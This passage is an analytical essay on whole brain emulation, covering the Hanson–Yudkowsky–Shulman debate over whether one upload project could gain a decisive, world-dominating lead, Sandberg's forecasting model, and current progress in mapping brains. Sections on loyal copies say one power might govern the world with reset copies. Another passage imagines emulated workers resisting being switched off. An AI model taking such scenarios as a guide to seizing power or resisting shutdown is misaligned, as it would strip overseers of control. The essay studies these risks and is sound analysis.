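If a is below 1, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If a is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after T/(a − 1) years. Under this assumption, Shulman overstated the effect of hardware. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but only a determines whether the doublings get faster.

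Physical limits on e would end any explosion, because every emulated researcher needs some minimum amount of computing. If a is 1.5 and the ceiling is a thousand times the starting efficiency, a project that began with 30,000 uploads would reach the ceiling after about 22 months. From then on, knowledge would grow by the same amount every year, but the project would have 30 million researchers.

Even weak feedback could create a large lead if the leader had enough computers. Shulman thought that a government could hand over enough of the country's server farms to run many millions of copies. Suppose the project starts with one million copies and a is only 0.5. After a year its software would be almost 18 times as efficient as at the start, so a rival one year behind would need almost 18 times as much computing power to run each upload. The project would have enough spare computing power for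 the first million copies only if there were a large hardware overhang when the first upload worked.

These figures assume that a million researchers learn a thousand times as much in a year as a thousand researchers do. Yudkowsky himself rejected that assumption in 2011, when he said that hiring twice as many researchers produces twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. If progress instead rises with the square root of the number of researchers, starting from the original 3,000, a million uploads would make the software only 1.8 times as efficient in a year. The project could avoid some of this loss by running fewer uploads at higher speed, since one fast mind doesn't have to coordinate with anybody. Copies of the same engineer may also help less than a varied team, because they are likely to have many of the same ideas.

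### What is an upload engineer worth to her owner?

Hanson called Shulman's argument a "basic economic confusion". He wrote that a profitable product makes its owner rich, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader could use its own uploads as researchers, and that whoever had the cheapest uploads would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by making a choice.

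Suppose it costs the leader $20 an hour to run an upload engineer, and other firms would pay $200 an hour to rent her. By Hanson's accounting, each hour she spends on the leader's own research costs the leader $200, because it gives up that much rent. A rival that rents her pays the same, so the leader grows richer but its research is no cheaper than anyone else's.

Yudkowsky said the leader would get its uploads "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would snowball. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to trade with one another at cost. In practice, he wrote, conglomerates usually become more efficient when broken up.

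Hanson is right if the leader rents out its uploads, but Shulman expected the leader to keep them. Selling the technology would eventually let others learn how it worked and end the monopoly, so even an owner who cared only about profit might spend some time improving the uploads before selling. Rivals couldn't rent the uploaded engineer in the meantime. A rival spending $1 billion a year on human engineers at $200 an hour would get 5 million hours of work, while the leader would get 50 million hours from its uploads for the same money. The leader would also give up less than $200 in rent for many of those hours, because renting out tens of thousands of identical engineers would push down their price.

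James Miller, an economist who also contributed to the exchange, noted that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed. Even with the money, the rival would still need time to discover a cheaper design.

Yudkowsky and Hanson narrowed their disagreement in a live debate in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson granted that emulation has a sharp threshold, because an almost correct emulation is useless, while a correct one works as well as a person and its makers can produce many of them. He saw a risk that one group would gain great economic power if computers were already cheap when somebody crossed that threshold, but he thought computers were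 relatively unlikely to be cheap by then.

An audience member asked about a brain running twenty times faster than normal. Hanson answered that if every team had uploads like that, the economy would grow faster but no team would gain on the others. A team would gain an advantage only if its uploads were more cost-effective than its competitors'. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Shulman in which a team whose uploads ran 10% faster soon supplied the whole market. Hanson doubted that being 10% better, or even twice as good, at one thing usually matters that much. Yudkowsky then conceded the point for real, inefficient markets. He had just mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst ones took ten years to go out of business. A rival might survive for years with uploads that cost twice as much, but an 18-fold difference is far larger than the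 fivefold gap between those factories.

The audience voted 45 to 40 for the motion before the debate and 33 to 32 against it afterwards. Hanson wrote that he had "won" by gaining votes, though he added that people could probably infer little about him from this because contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a forum post about the event, pointed out that the swing was smaller than the number of people who stopped voting.

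### Secrets and governments

A project that keeps its uploads to itself also has to keep its methods secret. Hanson argued that firms rarely manage this for long and often don't try very hard. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take its secrets with them, but it gains from the secrets that leak from its neighbours. Yudkowsky answered that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to make the necessary sacrifices, citing the US National Security Agency.

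Shulman thought it was quite common to keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He noted that the wartime American atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but kept its secrets from Germany much better. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States. One commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* argued that four years would be a very long time for a project with uploads, but admitted that software is easier to steal. Shulman suggested that a project could sell its uploads' work online while keeping the uploads on its own machines. That would reduce the risk of theft, but anyone who obtained a copy of the files would have the trained workers as well as the design.

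How much a lead is worth depends on how fast everything else is changing. Hanson forecast an economy that doubles every month, and in 2011 he remarked that a year is a long time in such an economy. At that rate, a one-year lead would be twelve doublings, or about a 4,000-fold difference in output. That doesn't refute him, because the year would begin with uploads too expensive to change anything. The dangerous period would start when one project's uploads became cheaper than human engineers and end when a rival's did. Nobody in the exchange estimated how long that period would last.

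Shulman doubted that governments would leave a private firm alone during this period, because uploads would push wages below what humans need to live on and upset the military balance. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood this would very probably nationalise the firm. The lead would then belong to a country, which could provide far more hardware than investors could. He thought such a country might prevent others from developing uploads and become the only real power in the world.

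Hanson thought these fears sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Nuclear weapons are only good for war, he wrote, but firms and countries would adopt uploads for the same reason they adopt any other cheaper way of producing things. He argued that a leading country would have the same selfish reasons not to wreck the world around it that the rich and powerful had always had. Shulman replied that those reasons largely come down to being able to trade with other people or tax them, and would weaken once human labour was worth less than it cost to keep a human alive. He didn't claim that war was inevitable, but he wanted countries to coordinate their development of the technology so that nobody would have to trust the leader's motives.

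Yudkowsky was less worried about governments, at least on AI. He said in 2011 that when a government tries to develop AI, nothing happens. Hanson allowed that secrecy makes sense for a weapon during a total war, but he thought that in peacetime a country usually gains more by sharing in the world's research than by hiding its own.

A government that seized a project would put its country further ahead of foreign rivals if it then added a great deal of hardware or stopped leaks that a company would have tolerated. The seizure alone wouldn't extend the lead. Both steps seem plausible for a government that understands what it has taken, but other governments would have the same reasons to take over the projects on their own territory.

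### Would the copies stay loyal?

Anyone who wanted to use a million uploads to gain power would need their cooperation. Hanson expected a profit-seeking project to scan sane people who commanded high wages, and he thought such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal. He pointed out that twins quarrel and ideological movements split into factions. He doubted that early copies would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel, and he thought it would take time to learn how to change human nature.

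Shulman didn't think anybody would have to change it. Copies of a carefully chosen person start with the same aims. Their makers could test some of them thoroughly and regularly replace the rest with fresh copies from a saved file, before experience had changed their loyalties much.

Two years later, Shulman (2010) developed the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Suppose an employer saves a copy of a worker at her best moment of the week, when she is rested and interested in the work. For each short job, the employer starts a fresh copy from that file and deletes it when the job is done, before it gets tired or bored. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but only if the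 copies accept being deleted.

The same willingness would make training much more effective. A superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the others to free their computers. If wages had fallen to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let the group outbid other uploads for the computers that uploads need to stay alive. Shulman concluded that superorganisms of some kind would probably come to dominate an unregulated upload economy.

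He thought the project might find willing people. Some philosophers hold that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and people who agree might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting one evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. The project would need only a few such people, because it could copy them.

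A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of people it trusted, and replace the copies before their values drifted. That would make it easier for one power to govern the whole world. Shulman regarded this as both a danger and an opportunity, because the power might be a permanent tyranny or might restrain competition that would otherwise force uploads to give up everything humans value. Rival superorganisms might also use such copies as treaty inspectors.

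However, resetting the copies often would interfere with research. An engineer reset to last month's file loses everything she has learned since, except what she wrote down. The project could save her again after she learned something important, but it would then have to check that her loyalties hadn't also changed. Frequent resets would suit guards and clerks much better than the researchers in Shulman's loop.

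Shulman also argued that Hanson's forecast depends on obedient uploads. In his post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", he imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, who live on a company's servers and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another person, Bob, do the new work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so the company is about to switch them off. Shulman doubted that they would accept this. They could look for allies among the many other uploads who expected to be switched off too.

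If uploads would rebel, the human owners in Hanson's forecast are likely to lose their property. If the owners can make whole populations of uploads accept deletion, a project can probably also make its uploads help it gain power. Hanson could answer that law and habit might keep millions of unrelated uploads paying their debts without making them loyal to any one leader, which is roughly how human societies get people to accept eviction. But law and habit seem less likely to work on uploads who expect eviction to kill them.

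### People running on silicon

Yudkowsky didn't regard Hanson's story as a Singularity. He wrote that uploads are "just people in silicon instead of carbon". In his view, a society of fast uploads would be a human society running at higher speed, neither an intelligence explosion in Good's sense nor a point beyond which prediction fails.

Yudkowsky thought this would change as soon as anyone could upgrade the uploads, which he suspected would happen early. Hanson had assumed that engineers would make uploads hundreds or thousands of times cheaper to run. Yudkowsky compared that to emulating a whole bird and then making the emulation far more efficient without knowing how birds fly. He argued that anyone who could make uploads that much cheaper to run without driving them insane would understand enough to make them smarter.

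Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If so, engineers could make it much more efficient without a theory of intelligence, by removing parts of the model one at a time and checking whether the upload still behaved normally. But this method stops working once only the necessary detail is left, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to any efficiency gains beyond that point.

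Chalmers also doubted that emulation by itself leads beyond human intelligence. He called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms are probably extendible, since a better algorithm or longer training can give a better result. Biological reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Emulation isn't either, because once the copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

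Emulation might still speed up the discovery of an extendible method. Chalmers suggested that uploads on fast hardware or in large groups could do the research sooner than humans would, that researchers might modify emulated brains, and that they could learn from simulations how thinking works. In 2008 Shulman had raised a similar point with Hanson about writing AI directly, asking whether a million fast copies of a brilliant scientist, with working brains to experiment on, would really find it so hard.

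A project could gain a decisive lead without making its researchers more intelligent. In Shulman's loop, they only become cheaper to run and more numerous. But if all they can achieve is cheaper emulation, the loop ends when e reaches its maximum.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this kind of growth to last. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will become smarter at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. He warns against extending curves that are heading for infinity. For example, world population rose faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

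His main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars companies spent on research. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

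Thorstad considers the reply that machines might be better than people at making discoveries. He partly agrees, because human researchers struggle to learn everything earlier researchers discovered, and machines should find that easier. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, no matter who is working on it.

However, the chip figures don't show that a loop of self-improvement would slow down. In the calculation above, growth accelerates whenever a is greater than 1, and we can use the same figures to estimate a roughly for chips. From 1971 to 2014, research effort doubled about every ten years, while transistor counts doubled about every two. If the accumulated stock of research grew as fast as the yearly effort, transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of the stock, so a was about 5. Even if the stock in 1971 was only one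 year's work, a would be about 2.7. Ideas did get harder to find, but the gains from each one more than made up for the extra difficulty.

If emulation software improved in the same way, a project's researchers would multiply faster than their problems became harder. That is a big assumption, because chip designers also had new factories and a growing market to pay for them, and no one has measured how quickly researchers can make an emulated brain cheaper to run. An emulation also has to keep behaving like the same person, which leaves less room for improvement than the transistor had. The value of a could easily start high and then drop below 1 once researchers had made the easy improvements. Hanson's forecast of improvement by several factors of ten, followed by much harder work, fits this pattern.

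The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that progress might speed up just after the first emulation worked. Programmers might replace groups of neurons with simpler models, for example, or emulate people with different talents. In reply, Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly and denies only that they would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns before long. He also says that falling research productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know now. A decisive lead might not require more than that. If a hundredfold fall in costs were enough to leave every rival behind, a project would have its lead even if it couldn't cut costs that much again.

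He also objects that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings. The chess example is weaker than it sounds because the rating scale is logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. The objection also matters less for uploads than for other machines, because twice as much hardware can run twice as many uploads, even if it makes none of them smarter.

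Chalmers had anticipated the worry about diminishing returns. His argument for an intelligence explosion relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepted that the thesis might fail. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation and then to 2.5%, the total gain would level off at about 21%. But he argued that the thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach superintelligence. Thorstad replies that the evidence for even this is a single example, the difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful.

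Yudkowsky instead drew evidence from the evolution of the brain. In Sotala's summary for Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argues that natural selection met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. This is some reason to think that better minds than ours are within reach. But it is a single case, and Hanson explains human success mostly by language and culture instead of better brain design. The evidence also doesn't show how much computing power it would take to run the brains we already have.

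The most direct objection to Shulman's loop is about bottlenecks. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the other tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Upload engineers might write and test code very quickly but still have to wait for new chips, electricity, or scans of more brains. If a tenth of their work couldn't be sped up, a project one year ahead could do at most ten years' worth of ordinary research before its rival caught up, or two years' worth if half the work couldn't be sped up.

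## Would anyone see it coming?

A project can't start a million uploads unless there are already enough computers to run them. Whether there are depends on which requirement for brain emulation researchers meet last: computing power, scanning, or neuroscience (here, knowing how to turn a scan into a model that runs). Which requirement comes last also affects how much warning outsiders get. Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of the book. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described what would happen in each case and tried to estimate how likely each is.

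### Twenty years of mice, or no sign at all

Suppose researchers can scan any brain and model it correctly, but nobody can afford a computer big enough to emulate a human one. They can still emulate smaller animals. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts a mouse brain at about 70 million neurons and a human brain at about 86 billion, so a human emulation of the same kind would need roughly 1,200 times as much computing power. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it would take about 20 years for the cost of running a human emulation to fall to what the mouse emulation cost at the start.

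A rich project could emulate a human sooner by spending 1,200 times as much, but an upload that expensive would replace few workers. Better software could also shorten the wait by almost seven years for each tenfold gain in efficiency. Even so, anyone following the field would see working emulations of flies and then mice long before cheap human uploads, and Sandberg expects plenty of warning in this case.

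The warning could be much shorter if neuroscience is the last problem to be solved. Imagine that laboratories have complete maps of several mouse brains and one human brain, and more than enough computing power, but don't know the rule by which synapses change as an animal learns. Every model they build stops behaving sensibly within minutes. After fifteen years, most funders have given up. Then a small group finds the rule. If it works in much the same way in mice and people, the correction that fixes the mouse model might fix the human one a few months later. Sandberg warns that such a breakthrough could come when most people think the field has made no progress for years and isn't worth watching.

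A commenter in the reading group suggested that emulation might arrive unusually abruptly. Most technologies improve smoothly because engineers design them a piece at a time, whereas emulating a brain is more like "stealing" a finished design. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby, better lock-picking tools would give us no nanotechnology until we opened the door. But somebody would probably emulate a mouse brain first, which is like opening a smaller store with a similar lock. How much warning that gave would depend on how soon afterwards they could emulate a human brain.

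If scanning comes last, a few people may be copied many times. Suppose scanning a person costs $10 billion, and a computer that can run one upload costs $1 million. Scanning a second contract lawyer would then cost as much as making 10,000 more copies of the first. An employer would pay for the second scan only if the new lawyer were much better or could do something the first couldn't learn. The choice of whom to scan first would matter a great deal, because those few people's skills and habits would spread through whole professions.

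### Computers that are already waiting

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang, for AI, as a situation where there are enough computers to run many powerful systems before anyone has the software. Once one system works, its makers can run a large number of them. If the software is instead ready while the hardware is still expensive, the first systems are likely to remain rare for a while.

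Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) began with a popular forecast that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Several researchers had argued that computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that human-level AI would follow within two decades after that. Sandberg's blog summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), finds the hardware forecast plausible but questions whether AI would follow so soon. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps progress in AI depended on ideas that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten.

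That evidence is weaker now, because much of the later progress in AI came from training neural networks with far more computing power. But Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion doesn't depend on whether ideas or hardware were holding AI back in 2010. If the ideas come easily, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. There will be little computing power left for a second copy, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware improves. If the ideas are hard to find, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for them, so when they succeed they can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones.

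So an early singularity should start gradually, and a late one should be sharp. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth one. He added that the same reasoning applies to brain emulation if slow progress in neuroscience delays it. Hanson, who in 1994 forecast a "sharp transition" to uploads, has also argued that delay would make the change more sudden.

If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1,024-fold (2^10) in 20 years. Suppose the computer for one upload costs $1 billion when a project can first afford it, but the neuroscience takes another 20 years. By then the same computer would cost about $1 million, so a billion-dollar project could start with about 1,000 uploads instead of one. The table shows how much more computing power a dollar buys after other delays.

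| Delay after hardware is ready | Doubling every two years | Doubling every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32 times as much | 6 times as much |
| 20 years | 1,024 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 40 years | About 1 million times as much | 1,024 times as much |

Even if computers become cheap enough to buy a thousand times as many, a project still has to wait for factories to make them, unless somebody has already bought them for another purpose. AI data centres are the obvious source, since the large brain models that Schons describes run on graphics processors (GPUs), as most AI does.

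If neuroscience comes last, there will probably be both little warning and a large overhang. Shulman's project with a million loyal engineers is most plausible when outsiders have had the least reason to prepare for it.

### Sandberg's 100,000 runs

Sandberg tried to put numbers on all this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many times and counts the outcomes. In his model, somebody can emulate a human brain once four conditions hold:

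- Computers are powerful enough to run the brain at the necessary level of detail.
- Some project has enough money to buy that much computing power.
- A scanner can capture at least one whole human brain at that level of detail.
- Neuroscientists know how to turn the scan into a model that runs.

For each run, he drew the following quantities.

| Quantity | How Sandberg chose it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Around the electrical behaviour of individual cells, with a spread of about one level on the 2008 roadmap's scale |
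| Budget for computers | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve that fits a random resample of historical data and eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Time from that start to a working scanner | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
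| Time from that start to the necessary neuroscience | A much wider range, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The more detailed the emulation, the more parts the computer must simulate and the more computing power the project needs. Forecasters can then use the budget and the price trend for computing power to work out the year when the project can afford enough. Emulation arrives only when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready, so the date depends on whichever takes longest.

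Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In a fifth of them, emulation never arrived because computing power levelled off too soon. In the rest, there was an even chance that it arrived before 2064. Half of the arrivals fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. Across all scenarios, the chance of emulation before 2064 was about 40%.

Hardware came last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But these shares changed a great deal when Sandberg replaced his main hardware data with figures Nordhaus published in 2001. He also tried a version in which computing power grows exponentially without levelling off.

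| Hardware assumption | Median arrival, if it arrives | Middle half of arrivals | Hardware never good enough | Last bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% of runs | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Levels off, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% of runs | Hardware 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Never levels off | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

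The exponential version gives the latest dates. Its curves follow the long-run trend in computing, which is slower than the growth after 2000, so they take longer to reach the necessary computing power.

Two reasonable sets of historical prices therefore give opposite answers about whether hardware or neuroscience is more likely to come last. Quoting the 56% without the 32% would overstate the evidence that we will have plenty of warning.

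The simulation also complicates the rule that late singularities are sharp. Runs in which hardware came last tended to finish later than the others, partly because some of them needed nearly all the computing power their curve would ever provide. Shulman and Sandberg's rule works if we hold fixed the computing power a brain needs, because each year of delay in the neuroscience then adds to the overhang. But nobody knows how much that is. If there are still no uploads in 2080, the reason might be that brains are much harder to run than people had thought, and then there would be no spare computing power.

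### Ten quadrillion uploads for a million dollars

Sandberg also measured what he called overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. He chose $1 million because he thought an emulation would start to compete with human workers at roughly that cost.

When hardware comes last, overshoot is at most one and can be as low as a thousandth. At the low end, the first upload needs a billion-dollar computer. If computer prices halved every two years, uploads would take another 20 years to become competitive, giving the public more time to react after the first one was working.

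Overshoot can be enormous when scanning or neuroscience comes last. The most typical runs stayed below a factor of 1,000, but about a quarter reached several billion and a tenth reached 10^16. At 10^16, $1 million would pay for more than a million uploads for every person alive today. These extremes occur when the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved for many decades.

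Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take these cases, and there is good reason to dismiss the largest ones. In 5% of his hardware curves, a dollar in 2100 buys at least 3 × 10^52 instructions per second. Sandberg cites an estimate that a computer storing bits in single atoms could perform about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. At that rate, a dollar would have to buy about three billion tonnes of computer. A factor of 1,000 is more plausible, because it requires only a 20-year delay after emulations could first have been affordable.

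The model leaves out several things that could change the results. It doesn't include the price of electricity, although in some runs a single emulation would use more power than the world generated in 2010. It counts only processing speed, but Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that memory and the connections between chips are the tighter hardware limits for mammal brains. It also assumes that the neuroscience problem can be solved. Sandberg saw no way to estimate the chance that it can't, so the median forecast of 2064 applies only if emulation is possible.

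He wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can change it and see how the predictions change.

### Which requirement will probably come last?

The guess about hardware most needs changing now. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than computing power does. Schons, who led that project, estimates that 20,000 GPUs could run a human-scale model made of the simplest kind of artificial neuron, though moving data between the chips would slow it down.

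There is already a hardware overhang for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. By Schons's estimate, a single computer chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, enough for six worms. Researchers published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but forty years later no one has faithfully emulated the worm, so emulation must require something more than computing power and a wiring diagram.

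If human emulation follows the same pattern, we can roughly estimate the overhang. Schons guesses that the first human emulation might arrive in the late 2040s, about 22 years from now. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, computing will be about 2,000 times cheaper by then, and an emulation that needs 20,000 GPUs today will cost as much to run as ten GPUs do now. A project with the budget for 20,000 GPUs today could then start with about 2,000 uploads. If simulating neurons faithfully takes a hundred times as much computing power, the project could start with about 20. If it takes ten thousand times as much, hardware becomes the last bottleneck again.

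However, "data" covers two of Sandberg's requirements, which have different implications for advance warning. One is the anatomy of a particular brain, which comes from scanning. The other is knowledge of how neurons and synapses behave and change, which mostly requires experiments on living tissue. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds it unclear which will take longer. Nobody knows how many measurements of how neurons change researchers will need. The memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million, a minor expense next to scanning, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion and dominate the budget.

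A scanning effort would be hard to miss. According to the memo, scanning one human brain in a year with an improved version of current methods would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Even if a government hid the purpose of such a factory, it would struggle to hide the orders for parts. Researchers would also almost certainly scan whole mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for something they forgot to record.

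A missing discovery in neuroscience would be harder to see coming. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to be able to map much larger brains than they can record neuron by neuron. Modellers will therefore need a way to work out what a neuron does from its shape and molecules alone. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. If someone makes it work after laboratories have scanned human brains in enough detail, scans that had looked useless might quite suddenly yield working models.

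Even then, the last steps would take some time. In the memo's scenario, a superintelligent AI takes over the research tomorrow. Growing neurons and testing how they change would still take 3 to 12 months, checking the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. Since each step largely depends on the one before, the total is 7 to 20 months. Human researchers would be much slower. But a project that already had suitable human scans could skip the scanning, and if its mouse models were also ready for testing, outsiders might have only a few months between a convincing mouse upload and a working human one.

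Neuroscience therefore seems more likely than hardware to be the last requirement met, with scanning almost as likely. That implies less warning than Sandberg's main result suggests, although anyone who follows the animal work is unlikely to be taken completely by surprise. The general public might still miss the signs. If a laboratory announced that its virtual mouse had learned a maze and remembered it the next day, most newspapers would greatly underestimate the importance of the news.

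### How have forecasts like these fared?

Forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They often differed by 50 years, and 34 of them placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The paper found little support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of the 55 predictions checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

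The paper's best-known claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. Some people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The corrected data no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference, but they still show wide disagreement and many predictions of dates about twenty years away.

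Armstrong and Sotala distinguished forecasts of "grind" (a lot of hard work and money) from forecasts of insight. People are fairly good at predicting how long a large but well-understood project will take, but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when somebody would solve such a problem, because they recognised how hard insight is to forecast.

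Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI whose supporters had made a convincing case that only laborious work was left. That still seems fair for scanning and computing, where costs change fairly steadily and engineers can count the machines they need. It is less convincing for working out the rules by which synapses change. Sandberg made the same distinction in his model, comparing scanning to the Human Genome Project. He thought that by the time researchers learned what kind of problem the neuroscience was, it would be too late to help with forecasting.

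Schons predicts a human emulation in just over twenty years, in the range where failed AI forecasts also cluster. His error bars are very wide, adding 20 to 50 years. His prediction has a better basis than most in the database, because he bases it on the cost of each step and on interviews with more than 50 researchers.

It also includes nearer-term predictions that people can check. Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts forecast best when they soon find out whether they were right, and most AI forecasters never did. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, or by about 2034, and a mouse in the 2030s if that succeeds. If 2034 passes without a convincing emulation of a fly or fish, the predicted date for humans should move later too. But if the delay comes from a gap in neuroscience, computers will probably keep getting cheaper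 while researchers work to fill it, and the eventual change could be more sudden.

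## How close is anyone to emulating a human brain?

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal's brain. Researchers are getting much better at mapping brains, but they still can't turn a map into a model that reproduces all of the animal's behavior.

When Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, emulation was mostly theoretical. The worm *C. elegans* was the only animal with a complete connectome, and neuroscientists could record at most a few thousand neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues, who reassessed the field seventeen years later, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

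### What has improved since 2008

Zanichelli and colleagues judge progress on three capabilities: recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and building a model from both.

Researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in the outer layers of a mouse's brain. They engineer the neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. At that scale they get only about two images a second, which is far too slow to show each electrical spike. Nobody has individually recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal. The best attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons.

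Mapping has become much cheaper. Reconstructing the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron.

Modellers still lack data, despite better software and hardware. Very few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's nervous system. Even a good recording can fit several models. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A might be exciting B, or a third neuron might be exciting both. To find out, an experimenter has to switch on A alone and watch B. Optogenetics makes this possible by giving neurons a gene that lets light turn them on or off.

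*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of the report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), also lists the minimum a model needs to count as an emulation. It must include nearly all the brain's neurons, use an accurate connectome, and distinguish between types of cell. Each neuron must at least be a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires, and the model must run on the timescale of real spikes. A model could meet these conditions and still be a poor copy, so its makers would also have to measure how well its predictions match the real animal. The list doesn't mention learning, although Schons argues that any viable emulation must include it.

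### Why is there still no emulated worm?

The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show what each synapse and neuron does, and the worm makes that surprisingly hard to measure.

Many of the worm's neurons pass on signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of firing spikes. Electrodes can measure these signals precisely, but only in a few cells at a time, and only after somebody has cut the worm open and fixed it in place. Filming a crawling worm is difficult too. Schons notes that its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes.

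The worm's neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals, called neuropeptides, that act on cells the neurons don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of neuropeptides, signals often spread differently than expected from the connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included these chemicals.

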